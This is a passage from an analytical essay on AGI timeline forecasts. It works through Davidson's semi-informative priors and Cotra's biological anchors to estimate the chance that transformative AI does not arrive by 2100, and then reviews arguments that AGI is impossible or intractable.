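The formula implies that AGI will arrive eventually if people keep trying, although it gives a 20% chance that this will take more than 1,200 years. Davidson therefore gives some starting weight to AGI being impossible and updates it after each failure. He chose this weight by judgement rather than deriving it from arguments that AGI is impossible.

Suppose the weight in 1956 is 20%. If AGI is impossible, 64 years of failure were certain. If it is possible, they had a probability of 82.4%. Bayes' rule, which says how to revise a probability in the light of evidence, then gives:

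weight on impossible in 2020 = 0.20 / (0.20 + 0.80 × 0.824) = 23%

This leaves a 77% chance that AGI is possible, in which case it has an 18% chance of arriving by 2100. Multiplying the two gives an overall chance of about 14%. The chance that AGI does not arrive by 2100 is therefore about 86%, made up of a 23% chance that it is impossible and a 63% chance that it is possible but arrives later.

The weight on impossibility hardly changes here because failure was likely whether or not AGI is possible. It rises much more for an optimist who starts with a first-trial probability of 1/10. The chance of 64 failures in a row is then only 9/73, or 12%, if AGI is possible. Failure is about eight times as likely if AGI is impossible, so the weight on impossibility rises from 20% to 67%.

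The table shows this for several first-trial probabilities. The figures for 2020 and 2036 are Davidson's, and those for 2100 come from continuing his calculation.

| First-trial probability | Weight on impossible in 2020 | AGI by 2036 | AGI by 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1/1000 | 21% | 1.2% | 6% |
| 1/300 | 23% | 3.2% | 14% |
| 1/100 | 29% | 6.3% | 23% |
| 1/50 | 37% | 7.9% | 26% |
| 1/20 | 52% | 7.7% | 23% |
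| 1/10 | 67% | 5.9% | 17% |

With these settings, the chance of AGI by 2100 peaks at about 26%, when the first-trial probability is roughly 1/44. A higher first-trial probability lowers the forecast, because the failure to build AGI since 1956 then becomes stronger evidence that AGI is impossible, and this outweighs the higher yearly chance of success.

Davidson finds the jumps to 52% and 67% implausibly large and treats them as a strong reason to keep the first-trial probability below 1/20. He is partly choosing the input based on the answer it gives. Someone who really had expected AGI within a decade of Dartmouth might reasonably have concluded by 2020 that something was badly wrong with the idea.

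### The final range

Counting each calendar year as one trial gives the same weight to years with very different amounts of research. Davidson therefore also defines a trial as a 1% increase in the total years of work AI researchers have ever done, or as a 1% increase in the largest amount of computation ever used to develop an AI system. Both quantities were growing fast. He estimates that the number of AI researchers was growing by about 11% a year, compared with 4.3% for American research as a whole, so each calendar year contained more trials than a year in a typical field. His central estimate of the probability of AGI by 2036 is 4% when trials are calendar years, 8% when they are based on researcher-years, and 15% when they are based on computation.

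He then mixes the three versions, gives some weight to impossibility, and lowers the weight of any version that made AGI by 2020 likely. The main settings and results are:

| | Low | Central | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| First-trial probability (per year) | 1/1000 | 1/300 | 1/100 |
| Starting weight on calendar years | 50% | 30% | 10% |
| Starting weight on researcher-years | 30% | 30% | 40% |
| Starting weight on computation | 0% | 30% | 40% |
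| Starting weight on impossible | 20% | 10% | 10% |
| AGI by 2036 | 1% | 8% | 18% |
| AGI by 2100 | 5% | 20% | 35% |
| Residual at 2100 | 95% | 80% | 65% |

The high estimate also puts 80% of its weight on a start around 2000, when computing power comparable to a human brain's first became affordable. Starting then excludes most of the failures since 1956 from the calculation, but the estimate still leaves a 65% chance of no arrival by 2100.

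The probability that AGI is impossible makes up only a small part of the 80% in the central estimate. The updates that Davidson reports for each kind of trial imply that this probability rises from 10% to about 13% by 2020. The other 67 points or so are the probability that AGI is possible but arrives after 2100.

Epoch AI's *Grokking "Semi-informative priors over AI timelines"* (2022), which explains Davidson's report, gives the central estimate as about a 6% chance of arrival by 2030, 11% by 2050 and 20% by 2100. The probability rises slowly partly because Davidson assumes that the rapid growth in effort ends. In the central case, spending on the largest training run reaches $1 billion by 2036. After that, spending stays flat and the number of researchers grows at an ordinary pace. If spending kept rising after 2036, the later decades would contain more trials and the probability of no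 arrival by 2100 would be lower.

The model assumes that research continues, so the 80% leaves out some futures that LEAP's 20% includes, such as a ban or a collapse of civilisation.

### Why the model leaves 80% and the experts 20%

The two figures differ mainly because Davidson deliberately ignores what AI systems can do. He excludes every achievement of AI research, any estimate of how close we are to AGI, comparisons between AI and the brain, and the opinions of AI researchers. His computation trials are a slight exception, since he uses estimates of the brain's computing power to set some of them. His calendar-year forecast would have been the same if the best AI system of 2020 had been no more capable than a pocket calculator, provided it had taken the same effort to build.

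Extending the calculation to the end of 2025 adds five more years without AGI. In the yearly version with a 20% starting weight on impossibility, those years lower the chance of AGI by 2100 from 14% to 13%. The model leaves out AI's enormous improvement over that period because it uses only the fact that AGI had not arrived.

So the 80% chance of non-arrival is a starting point, to which a forecaster should add the evidence that Davidson left out. He expected expert surveys and Cotra's work on computation to raise the probability of arrival. Moving from his 20% chance of arrival (odds of 1 to 4) to the experts' 80% (odds of 4 to 1) requires evidence that is 16 times as likely in a world where AGI arrives by 2100 as in a world where it doesn't. That is strong evidence, though seventy years of detailed results from AI research could plausibly supply it. A forecaster who thinks today's systems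 reveal little about AGI should stay closer to Davidson's figure than the experts do.

The definitions also differ, but that can't explain much of the gap. Davidson's is stricter than LEAP's on cost, since it requires AGI to cost no more than a human, but looser in that it doesn't require a panel's vote.

### Objections to the method

Hardly anyone thinks that AGI was as likely to arrive in 1957 as in 1997. Research builds on earlier research, so it is unrealistic to treat each year as an independent attempt with the same chance of success, as Davidson agrees. One remedy is to start counting later, say in 1966, after researchers had had time to lay some groundwork.

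He also tries a model in which AGI requires several separate tasks, each with its own unknown difficulty. The yearly chance of AGI then starts near zero, rises for some decades and slowly declines. He keeps the chance of success in the first 100 years at 25%, as in the simple version, so that only the shape of the curve changes. The chance of AGI by 2036 rises from 4.2% to 5.4% with two tasks, and to 6.9% with 100 tasks. The same calculation for 2100 gives 23% with two tasks, compared with 18% in the simple version. The more realistic model makes arrival somewhat more likely because it moves probability from the early years, which have already passed, to later ones.

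But this result depends on not knowing how many tasks remain. In another calculation, Davidson uses Laplace's optimistic rule but supposes that three independent tasks were still unsolved in 2020. The chance of AGI by 2036 then falls from 20% to 0.8%, and the chance by 2120 falls from 61% to 22%. Anyone who can name several independent unsolved problems therefore has reason to assign a higher probability to no arrival by 2100 than the simple model gives. If one discovery would solve all of the problems, however, they count as a single task.

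Davidson argues that any reasonable curve with the same inputs would change his result for 2036 by less than a factor of two. The shape of the curve matters more for 2100. With a first-trial probability of 1/100, using half a virtual success instead of one lowers the chance of AGI by 2100 from 33% to 23%.

The choice of reference classes is also open to criticism. Davidson compares AGI with successful technologies and mathematical conjectures, but reviewers of Davidson's report suggested other classes, including hard business problems and ancient ambitions such as immortality or turning lead into gold. He concedes that the choice is subjective and that a reasonable person could differ from his numbers by a factor of three or more. He replies that several weak arguments can together narrow the range, and that alchemy differs from AGI in ways the inputs can reflect. Alchemists began their search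 much earlier, no serious scientific field is working on it today, and there is more reason to suspect that it is impossible, whereas humans show that general intelligence can exist.

In the yearly version with no weight on AGI being impossible, the lowest first-trial probability that Davidson thinks defensible, 1/3000, gives about a 3% chance of AGI by 2100, and the highest, 1/50, gives 41%. That range is wide, but non-arrival is more likely than arrival throughout it, so the dispute matters less here than it seems.

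The method also works badly when there is a known finishing point, such as an amount of computation by which AGI would almost certainly exist. Its curves have long tails, so it can fit most of the probability before the finishing point only if it puts much of it near the start. Suppose a forecaster is sure that developing AGI takes more than 10²⁰ arithmetic operations, and 90% confident that it takes no more than 10⁴⁰. If each tenfold increase is a trial, the method makes AGI more than 50% likely by 10²³ operations. If she becomes 95% confident about the finishing point without learning anything about the early stages, the method makes AGI more than 50% likely by 10²¹.

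Davidson accepts this objection and recommends spreading the probability evenly over the tenfold increases instead. In one version of his forecast, he spreads it from the computation a human brain performs in two weeks to the computation in the brains of all our ancestors throughout evolution, and keeps 20% for even larger amounts. This version gives a 15% chance of AGI by 2036 if the largest training run costs $100 million by that year and 29% if it costs $100 billion, roughly twice what his standard computation trials give. A forecaster who believes in such a finishing point, and expects computing power to reach it well before 2100, has no reason to adopt his 80%.

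## What do estimates of the computing power required leave over at 2100?

Ajeya Cotra's 2020 biological anchors report estimates how much computation it would take to train a transformative model, and then the year in which a developer could first afford that much. Her best guess is about a 78% chance that the computation will be affordable by 2100, which leaves about a 22% chance that it won't be. In *Draft report on AI timelines*, Cotra warned that her particular numbers were "very much in flux".

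### From brains to a number of operations

Cotra asked how much computation it took to "train" the human brain. The question has several reasonable answers, which she calls anchors. Epoch AI sets them out in a visual summary of her report:

- The lifetime anchor is the computation that a brain performs from birth to age 32.
- The evolution anchor is the computation in all nervous systems since the first neurons. Cotra assumes about 10²¹ creatures alive at any time, each with the computing power of a nematode worm.
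- The genome anchor is the cost of training a model that has a brain's processing power but only as many adjustable parameters as the human genome has bytes.
- The three neural network anchors assume the same processing power, with as many parameters as today's networks of that size would have.

The neural network anchors differ in their "effective horizon", roughly the amount of experience a model needs before anyone can tell whether a small change has made it better or worse. Cotra's short horizon runs from one second to about 17 minutes, the medium horizon from there to about 12 days, and the long horizon from there to about 32 years. With a longer horizon, each training example takes more computation, and going from short to medium, or from medium to long, multiplies the computation by about 300.

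Cotra gave the anchors a combined weight of 90% and kept 10% for the possibility that all of them are far too low. For each anchor, the table shows the weight, the median number of operations required with 2020 algorithms, and the largest factor by which she thought better algorithms could reduce that number by 2100. The last column divides the median by that factor.

| Anchor | Weight | Median in 2020 | Largest saving | Median in 2100 |
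|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lifetime | 5% | 10²⁸ | 100-fold | 10²⁶ |
| Short horizon | 20% | 10³² | 100-fold | 10³⁰ |
| Genome | 10% | 10³³ | 1,000-fold | 10³⁰ |
| Medium horizon | 30% | 3 × 10³⁴ | 1,000-fold | 3 × 10³¹ |
| Long horizon | 15% | 10³⁷ | 10,000-fold | 10³³ |
| Evolution | 10% | 10⁴¹ | 100,000-fold | 10³⁶ |
| None of these | 10% | higher than all | | |

The medians are rounded figures from Epoch AI, whose summary swaps the weights of the short and long horizons. For comparison, training PaLM, Google's 2022 large language model, took about 2.5 × 10²⁴ operations.

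### What a developer could afford in 2100

Cotra assumed that the price of computation halves every 2.5 years until a dollar buys 10²⁴ operations, over a million times as many as in 2025. Better algorithms halve the computation required every 2 to 3.5 years, up to the limits in the table. Spending on the largest training run starts at $1 billion in 2025 and doubles every two years until it reaches 1% of the largest national economy. After that it grows with the economy, at 3% a year.

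The American economy produced about $21 trillion in 2020. At 3% a year it would produce about $220 trillion in 2100, and 1% of that is $2.2 trillion:

$2.2 trillion × 10²⁴ operations per dollar = about 2 × 10³⁶ operations

That is some 70,000 times the median for the medium-horizon anchor, and about twice the median for the evolution anchor.

Almost every input to this calculation stops improving long before 2100. Spending reaches its cap in the early 2040s, algorithms reach their limits by the mid-2050s, and the price of computation reaches its floor in the late 2070s at the earliest. After that, only economic growth increases affordable computation, and at 3% a year a tenfold increase takes 78 years. Extending the forecast to 2120 would therefore increase it by less than a factor of two. In this model, if transformative AI has not arrived by 2100, the remaining wait is usually very long.

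### Where the 22 points come from

The 10% weight on none of the anchors looks like almost half of the residual. But Cotra let that weight shrink to 3% by 2100, to allow for a breakthrough that turns a practically impossible training job into a feasible one. About 19 points are then left for futures in which one of the anchors is right and the computation is still too expensive. (Had she kept the 10% fixed, the residual would be about 28%, with 10 points for none of the anchors and 18 for computation that is still too expensive.)

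The evolution anchor contributes roughly 5 of the 19 points because its median requirement is close to the most a developer could afford. The rest comes from the upper ends of the other anchors, especially the long-horizon one. Each anchor is a range covering many powers of ten, so even one with an affordable median puts some probability on requirements above that limit.

In *Roodman's thoughts on biological anchors*, David Roodman, who reviewed the draft, objected to its "ecumenical" way of combining rival anchors. His objection matters here because the 22% left over at 2100 is an average that hardly anyone who trusts a single anchor would accept. Someone convinced by the medium horizon should put the probability of no transformative AI by 2100 at only a few percent, and someone convinced by the evolution anchor should put it at almost 50%.

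Cotra also ran the model with conservative and aggressive inputs. *Red teaming Holden Karnofsky's AI timelines* lists the resulting probabilities of transformative AI by 2036 as 2% and 45%, compared with a best guess of 18%. The conservative run has its median around 2090, so it leaves a little under a 50% chance that transformative AI does not arrive by 2100.

The floor on the price of computation matters for the 2100 estimate but is poorly supported. In a passage that Hadshar quotes, Cotra wrote that her hardware forecast was "most solid and plausible out to ~2040 or so" and probably wrong after that. She said she would bet on prices eventually falling below the floor, perhaps thanks to optical computing. If she was right, her model gives too high a probability that transformative AI does not arrive by 2100.

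The opposite worry is that prices stop falling much sooner. The blogger nostalgebraist called the whole model a wrapper around the assumption that Moore's law, the long-running fall in the cost of computing, continues. In Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* (2026), Scott Alexander thinks this objection mattered little because AGI seems on track to come before Moore's law breaks down. But it matters a great deal if AGI doesn't come early. If the price stayed at its 2025 level, $2.2 trillion would buy about 9 × 10²⁹ operations in 2100. That is less than the median requirement of every anchor except the lifetime one, and the residual would be well over half.

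### Affording the computation and building the system

The model estimates the year in which someone could pay for the training, which may not be the year transformative AI arrives. In a passage that Hadshar quotes, Cotra expects the model to overstate the chance of transformative AI in the very short term, because suitable data, robustness testing or regulatory compliance may be missing even when the computation is affordable. Over about fifty years, she expects it to understate the chance, because researchers would probably have found "an entirely different path" by then. She was willing to use the curve as a rough forecast of arrival only for 10 to 50 years ahead, a period that ends in 2070.

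In her view, then, the probability of non-arrival by 2100 is lower than 22%. The size of the adjustment depends on two probabilities that the model doesn't include. If there is a one in four chance that somebody finds another route in the futures where brute-force training stays unaffordable, the 22% falls to 0.22 × 0.75, or 16.5%. But if nobody can make the training work in a tenth of the futures where it is affordable, that adds 0.78 × 0.10, or 7.8 points, which brings the total to 24.3%.

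In *Forecasting transformative AI*, Karnofsky writes that training might fail even with enough computing power. Developers also need other things, above all a way to give the system a huge number of tries at tasks such as scientific research, and this may be prohibitively difficult. He doubts that it will be, because well-funded researchers would have to fail to solve the problem for decades. On balance, he thinks Cotra's report is more likely to be too conservative than too aggressive.

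The AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky extended the argument about other routes, saying that if existing methods were going to pay off only in the 2050s, people would probably discover better ones first. Alexander observes that no such paradigm change had come by 2026, and that AI had improved mainly through more computation and steadily better algorithms. Yudkowsky's argument still has some force for a forecast about 2100, since 74 years remain to find an alternative.

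### Superforecasters' inputs in the same model

The XPT's superforecasters had forecast several of the inputs to Cotra's model. The Forecasting Research Institute put their median forecasts into the model and kept her anchors and weights. The chance that the computation is affordable fell from about 8% to 3% for 2030, from 46% to 20% for 2050, and from 78% to 61% for 2100.

| | Cotra | XPT superforecasters |
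|---|---|---|
| Operations per dollar in 2025 | 4 × 10¹⁷ | 7 × 10¹⁷ |
| Price of computation halves every | 2.5 years | 4.1 years |
| Cost of the largest training run in 2025 | $1 billion | $35 million |
| Spending on it doubles every | 2 years | 8.4 years |
| Better algorithms halve the requirement every | 2 to 3.5 years | 1.6 years |
| Affordable by 2100 | 78% | 61% |
| Residual | 22% | 39% |

Most of the difference at 2100 comes from spending. With the superforecasters' inputs, the largest training run of 2100 costs about $17 billion, about 130 times less than Cotra's $2.2 trillion. Computing also gets cheaper more slowly, so each dollar buys four to five times less computation. Together, these differences reduce the affordable computation nearly 600-fold, which adds 17 percentage points to the residual, or about 6 points for each factor of ten. The superforecasters' faster algorithmic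 progress makes no difference by 2100, because algorithms reach the same limits with either set of inputs.

The 39% deserves little weight today. Hadshar compared the inputs with Epoch AI's estimates for 2023 and found that the superforecasters' figures were already inaccurate, even though they made their forecasts later than Cotra did and for an earlier date. Cotra's spending forecast has held up much better. The 61% was also not the superforecasters' own opinion. With their inputs, the model gives a 35% chance of transformative AI by 2070, while the superforecasters themselves gave AGI a 13% chance by then.

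### Davidson's takeoff model

Davidson's model based on years of research effort leaves an 80% chance that transformative AI does not arrive by 2100, but a later model by Davidson leaves a far smaller chance. The later model follows the transition from AI that automates part of the economy to AI that automates all of it. According to *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025), it estimates when AGI arrives using the same method as biological anchors. Davidson added a feedback loop in which AI that falls short of AGI speeds up research on chips and algorithms, and so brings AGI closer.

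He then ran a Monte Carlo analysis, which repeats the calculation many times with inputs drawn at random from the ranges he considers plausible. It gives an 89% chance that AI will be able to automate the entire economy before 2100, which leaves an 11% chance that it won't. Its median date for AGI is 2043.

Davidson's residual is half of Cotra's, probably because of the feedback loop in his model. Partial automation raises investment and output just when growth would otherwise slow down, whereas progress in Cotra's model slows as spending and technology reach fixed limits. An easier target doesn't explain the difference, since Davidson's median requirement is about 10³⁶ operations with the algorithms of 2022, some thirty times what Cotra's medium-horizon anchor requires with older ones. His curve still flattens, passing 80% around 2070 and gaining only 9 percentage points in the next three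 decades.

Cotra used single values for inputs such as the rate at which prices fall. Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research, whom Alexander quotes, thought this made her model overconfident. Ranges like Davidson's avoid this problem, but random draws from them still can't account for an obstacle that the model has no input for.

### What has changed since 2020

In *Two-year update on my personal AI timelines*, Cotra (2022) moved her median for transformative AI from 2050 to 2040, and gave it a 35% chance of arriving by 2036 and a 60% chance by 2050. She shortened her timeline because she had set a lower bar for what counts as transformative, had come to think that training on short-horizon tasks might be enough, and had seen AI improve faster than she expected. Regulation and the enormous investment required were among her reasons for not shortening it further.

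Her new dates allow only an estimate of the residual. The original model gave a 54% chance that the computation would not be affordable by 2050, and 32 of those 54 points (59%) fell between 2050 and 2100. Her revision leaves 40% after 2050. If 59% of that also falls before 2100, the residual is 0.40 × 0.41, or about 16%. Moving the median ten years earlier therefore lowers the residual by about 6 points, from 22%.

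In January 2026, Cotra published forecasts for that year, including a 10% chance that AI research and development would be almost fully automated. Weeks later, she wrote in Planned Obsolescence's *I underestimated AI capabilities again* that her forecasts for software engineering already felt much too conservative. By then she worked at METR, which measures AI systems by how long the tasks they can complete take a human expert.

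Alexander's retrospective finds that Cotra's and Davidson's forecasts went most wrong on algorithmic progress. Algorithms improved threefold a year, compared with an expected 1.3-fold, while the forecasts of spending and prices were close. "Effective" computation, which counts better algorithms as extra computing power, grew about 10.7-fold a year, compared with an expected 3.6-fold. Cotra had relied mainly on one study of image recognition, in which the computation needed to match AlexNet, a system from 2012, fell 44-fold in seven years. She then assumed slower progress for transformative AI. Later research found that the pace of algorithmic progress varies about tenfold with the difficulty of the task, and matching AlexNet was easy. When John Crox put measured values into Davidson's takeoff model in 2025, the estimated date for AGI moved to 2030.

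That error changes the median a lot but, by itself, barely changes the residual. At Cotra's pace, algorithms take 33 years to reach the maximum saving she allows for the evolution anchor, which is 100,000-fold. If they improve threefold a year, they take between ten and eleven years. Both rates reach the limit well before 2100, so the affordable share in 2100 is the same.

However, the limits on savings now look too low. Savings of threefold a year compound to 243-fold in five years, more than the 100-fold that Cotra allowed the short-horizon anchor for the whole century. At the rate of 6 points per factor of ten in the superforecasters' run, raising every limit a hundredfold would lower the residual by up to 12 points. The true effect is probably smaller, because the residual has less room to fall as it shrinks. Savings measured on today's language models also may not carry over to a transformative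 one.

Alexander considers the anchor with the shortest horizon ruled out, because AI already does most tasks that take people seconds and has not transformed the world. He also doubts that AGI will need a horizon of years, since people can divide most long projects into shorter pieces. He points out that discarding the extreme anchors hardly changes the model's estimates, because the high and low ones cancel out.

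They cancel out for the median but not for 2100. The lifetime and short-horizon anchors contribute almost nothing to the residual, because the computation they require becomes affordable long before then. Dropping these two spreads the same 22 points over 75% of the original weight, which raises the residual to about 29%. Dropping the long-horizon and evolution anchors instead lowers the residual by removing a large part of the 19 points. The evidence against the short horizons is stronger so far, because AI has already passed them, while the case against the long ones rests on an argument about how work can be divided.

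### Bans, wars and slumps

Even with perfect inputs, a model of required computation would contain almost no information about political or economic obstacles. It has no input for a ban, and a war that destroyed the chip industry could enter only as a guess about future prices, which would have to come from outside the model.

Economic growth has little effect on the calculation. If growth averages 1.5% a year until 2100 instead of 3%, the economy of 2100 is about a third of the size that Cotra assumed, and so is the largest training budget. At 6 points for each factor of ten, that adds about 3 points to the residual. A real slump of that length would probably add far more, by stopping the research and the factories that make computation cheaper, but the model misses this effect because it treats computing prices and growth as separate inputs.

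In *Disagreement with bio anchors that lead to shorter timelines*, Hobbhahn adjusted the anchor weights by hand to allow for wars, pandemics, disruptions of the world economy and "unknown unknowns", all of which pushed his dates later. He advised readers to ignore the adjusted weights and look only at the final curve, since the weights no longer described beliefs about computation. A separate probability for these events would be easier to check. For example, someone who accepts Cotra's 78% and sees a separate 10% chance that politics or disaster prevents arrival this century would put the probability of arrival by 2100 at 0.78 × 0.90, or about 70%. The 10% would have to be based on evidence about governments and catastrophes.

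## Could transformative AI be impossible or too hard for this century?

Cotra and Davidson assume in their models that enough research and computation will produce AGI, except that Davidson starts with a 10% or 20% probability that AGI is impossible. Several philosophers, physicists and cognitive scientists have tried to prove that it is impossible or nearly so.

Guerzhoy (2026), in *Taxonomizing Arguments for Language Model Skepticism*, uses the theory of computation to sort skeptics' arguments by the obstacle they describe. A task may be uncomputable, meaning no algorithm can do it. It may be intractable, meaning an algorithm exists but takes far too long. Or a fast algorithm may exist that no machine could learn from a feasible amount of data.

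### Gödel's theorem

In 1931 the logician Kurt Gödel proved that no consistent formal system containing a moderate amount of arithmetic can prove every arithmetical truth. For any such system S, he showed how to construct a sentence that in effect means "S cannot prove this sentence". If S proved the sentence, the sentence would be false. So if S proves only truths, it can't prove the sentence, which is therefore true.

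The philosopher J. R. Lucas argued in 1961 that this shows the mind is not a computer. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Lucas-Penrose Argument about Gödel’s Theorem* sets out his reasoning, which has four steps:

1. A machine that produces truths of arithmetic follows fixed rules, so its outputs are the theorems of some formal system S.
2. If S is consistent, the machine can never produce S's Gödel sentence.
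3. A human can see that this sentence is true.
4. So the human mind is not that machine.

Adding the Gödel sentence to the machine's rules doesn't help, because the enlarged machine has a new Gödel sentence and Lucas can start again.

The physicist Roger Penrose revived the argument in two books, in 1989 and 1994. Reducing Suffering's *Replies to the Lucas-Penrose Argument* quotes a summary of his version. Suppose a system F captures all of my reasoning. I know I reason soundly, so F is sound, and so is F′, which is F plus the assumption that I am F. I therefore know that the Gödel sentence of F′ is true. But F′ cannot prove that sentence, although it should be able to prove everything I can work out by assuming I am F. So F doesn't capture all of my reasoning.

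Both versions require people to know that their own reasoning is consistent, and nobody knows this. In classical logic everything follows from a contradiction, so an inconsistent system can prove any sentence, including its own Gödel sentence. A person who can't establish her own consistency can therefore conclude only that if her rules are consistent, the sentence is true, and a machine can prove that too. By Gödel's second theorem, a consistent system of this kind cannot prove its own consistency, so if we are machines, we should expect to be unable to establish ours.

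Lucas answered that human inconsistencies are mistakes which people correct when they notice them. He argued that a truly inconsistent reasoner would believe anything, even that she lives on Mars. But people could be inconsistent without believing everything, because the contradiction might lie too deep for anyone to draw conclusions from it, or because they might use a logic in which a contradiction doesn't imply every statement. Lucas also suggested that we have to assume our own consistency to think at all, but that assumption could be false even if we can't do without it.

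The philosopher Paul Benacerraf argued in 1967 that one must understand a system's rules to construct its Gödel sentence, and that the rules of a human mind may be too complicated for any human to understand. If so, Lucas's argument shows only that the mind is either not a machine or a machine we can't understand. Lucas replied that other mathematicians and computers could help construct the sentence.

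*A Note on the Lucas Argument* dismisses the argument as "a thoroughly dead horse", but separates it from Penrose's speculation that the brain works as a quantum computer. Penrose thinks that consciousness arises from quantum processes and that explaining it may take a revolution in physics. If he is right, an ordinary computer might never reproduce human thought. But as Guerzhoy notes, Penrose allows that thought may be a kind of computation that no Turing machine, the standard mathematical model of a computer, can perform. Engineers might then build a device that uses the same physics as the brain.

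### Minds as complex systems

Landgrebe and Smith (2022), in *Why Machines Will Never Rule the World*, argue that AGI is impossible for mathematical reasons. Jobst Landgrebe runs a German AI company and Barry Smith is a philosopher at the University at Buffalo. Landgrebe and Smith (2025) keep the same core argument in a longer second edition. Astral Codex Ten's *Your Book Review* (2023) condenses it to this:

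1. Building AGI requires emulating in software the kind of system that produces human-level intelligence.
2. Human intelligence comes from a complex dynamic system, the brain and nervous system.
3. Nobody can model such systems mathematically in a way that lets a computer emulate them.
4. So AGI is impossible, at least on computers.

The weather, the economy and nearly all systems in living organisms are complex in this sense, unlike a clock, which an engineer can isolate from its surroundings and describe with equations. The behaviour of these complex systems can depend on the distant past, averages don't describe them well, and they keep producing behaviour that nobody has seen before. Landgrebe and Smith conclude that no set of training examples can represent such a system, because the patterns change during sampling. The reviewer's example is the roundworm *Caenorhabditis elegans*. Biologists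 have mapped all the connections between its neurons, of which there are only 302, yet they still couldn't model its behaviour when the review appeared.

The first premise is the weak point, because a machine can match what a mind produces without modelling the mind. Chess programs beat every human player without emulating a human nervous system. Davidson defines AGI by its output and cost, and a collection of narrower systems working together would qualify. The reviewer adds that the brain does much besides produce intelligence, so it is unclear how many of its processes anyone would need to copy.

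Landgrebe and Smith reply that AGI requires mastering human language, which they think is also too complex and changeable for a machine to master. On this view, copying the brain's output is as hopeless as copying the brain. But people also learn language from a limited sample of a changing world, and cope with novelty by continuing to learn. The reviewer judged in 2023 that language models had already mastered syntax and were making progress on meaning. The models have improved since then, which makes the claim about language harder to defend, although fluency in conversation doesn't prove mastery of every social situation.

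In the University at Buffalo's *New book co-written by UB philosopher claims AI will "never" rule the world* (2022), Smith says that overcoming the barriers would take a revolution in mathematics greater than the invention of the calculus, and adds, "We are not holding our breath." Taken literally, this means that AGI needs an enormous discovery, which is a weaker claim than saying it is impossible.

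### Is human-like behaviour too hard to learn?

Computer scientists call a problem tractable if some method solves it in a time that grows only moderately with the size of the input. Suppose one method takes n² steps for an input of size n, and another takes 2ⁿ. For n = 100, the first takes 10,000 steps. The second takes about 10³⁰, or about 40,000 years on a computer doing a billion billion steps a second. Adding 1 to n doubles that time. A problem is intractable if every method of solving it has this kind of growth.

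Such results usually show only that every fast method fails on some inputs. The inputs people care about may still be easy. Guerzhoy gives the example of assigning true or false to many variables so that a list of conditions holds. This problem is believed to be intractable in general, but a computer can solve it quickly if each condition involves at most two variables.

Van Rooij, Guest and colleagues (2024), in *Reclaiming AI as a Theoretical Tool for Cognitive Science*, claim to prove that building human-like AI by machine learning is intractable. They accept that human thought is a form of computation, and therefore that an algorithm that behaves like a human exists, but they question whether anyone could find it.

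They imagine an engineer, Dr. Ingenia, who has error-free data and can use any learning method, present or future. She can draw as many examples as she likes from a distribution D, which pairs situations with the ways humans might behave in them. She has to find a program, no larger than her computer's memory allows, for which:

chance of human-like behaviour ≥ (number of human-like behaviours / number of possible behaviours) + a small margin

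If 5 of 100 possible behaviours are human-like in every situation, guessing succeeds 5% of the time. Her program must do slightly better than that, and she needs to find one only with some non-negligible probability. The argument then goes:

1. To build human-like AI by machine learning is to solve Dr. Ingenia's problem.
2. A fast method for her problem would also give a fast method for another problem, called Perfect-vs-Chance.
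3. Perfect-vs-Chance is intractable.
4. So no fast method for building human-like AI exists.

In Perfect-vs-Chance, the task is to look at examples with yes-or-no labels and say which of two things is true. Either a small, efficient program predicts every label, or no program of that size does noticeably better than a coin toss. The computer scientist Shuichi Hirahara had already proved that this problem is intractable. But someone with a fast learning machine could train it on the examples several times, test the results on new examples, and answer "perfect" if any did clearly better than chance. Since that would solve an intractable problem quickly, van Rooij and colleagues conclude that the learning machine can't exist. They infer that any AI built in the next few decades will at best be a "decoy" that seems human only until someone tests it rigorously.

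Guerzhoy (2024), in *Barriers to Complexity-Theoretic Proofs that "AGI" Using Machine Learning is Impossible*, objects that D changes meaning between the first two premises. D contains human behaviour in the first premise, but in the second it can be almost any data that a computer could generate efficiently. A machine might learn human behaviour very well and still fail on the artificial data of Perfect-vs-Chance, so its existence would not produce a contradiction.

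He shows the problem by applying the proof to a different task. ImageNet is a large collection of labelled photographs that neural networks learned to classify in 2012. Replacing "human behaviour" with "ImageNet labels" leaves the mathematics unchanged, and the proof then implies that this learning was intractable. It would even imply that a machine can't learn to tell bright images from dark ones. The proof does establish that some efficiently computable functions are too hard to learn, which computer scientists have known since the 1980s.

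Human behaviour has far more structure than arbitrary data. Chess moves, for example, obey the rules of chess. All learning methods depend on exploiting such regularities. *The Relativity of AGI* (2026) points out that all methods do equally badly when averaged over every possible pattern, so no learner is general in an absolute sense. But that is equally true of humans, and a machine only has to learn the patterns of the world that humans live in.

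One could try to repair the proof by arguing that some human behaviour is unlearnable. People can carry out complicated algorithms, including ciphers, with pen and paper, and no machine could learn to predict messages encrypted with a secret one-time key. Guerzhoy replies that this is not a natural or interesting problem, because learning obviously fails if the training data leaves out the key. For more ordinary algorithms, the training data might include the intermediate steps or working computer code.

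Guerzhoy's criticism appeared in 2026 in *Computational Brain & Behavior*, the journal that had published the original proof. It refutes the proof but does not prove the opposite. He says that nobody has shown human behaviour to be learnable, and that researchers may never find a suitable method for learning it.

In an older argument from intractability, the philosopher Jerry Fodor pointed to the "frame problem". When something happens, a thinker has to work out which of her beliefs it affects, and Fodor held that this is intractable in general. Guerzhoy observes that nobody claims humans always solve the problem exactly. They use approximations, and machines could do the same.

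### Missing ideas

A more modest claim is that AGI is possible but today's methods won't produce it. Yann LeCun, a pioneer of neural networks, is its best-known defender. According to Live Science's *AGI could now arrive as early as 2026*, he said in October 2024, when he was Meta's chief AI scientist, that current approaches are incompatible with human-level intelligence. He also urged researchers to drop the notion of AGI, because a single human masters only a narrow range of specialised tasks. In September 2026, Alliancy's *For Yann Le Cun, LLMs will not lead to human intelligence* reported that he still does not consider large language models a viable path to human-level intelligence.

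LeCun's main reason is that intelligence needs a world model, an internal picture of how things behave and what actions lead to. Guerzhoy reads this as a claim about learning. A large enough neural network could represent a world model, so the question is whether it can learn one from text. The computer scientist Judea Pearl has similarly argued that language models cannot reason about the effects of interventions. In the Cybernews poll of October 2026, about half of the AI researchers thought AGI requires a fundamental discovery.

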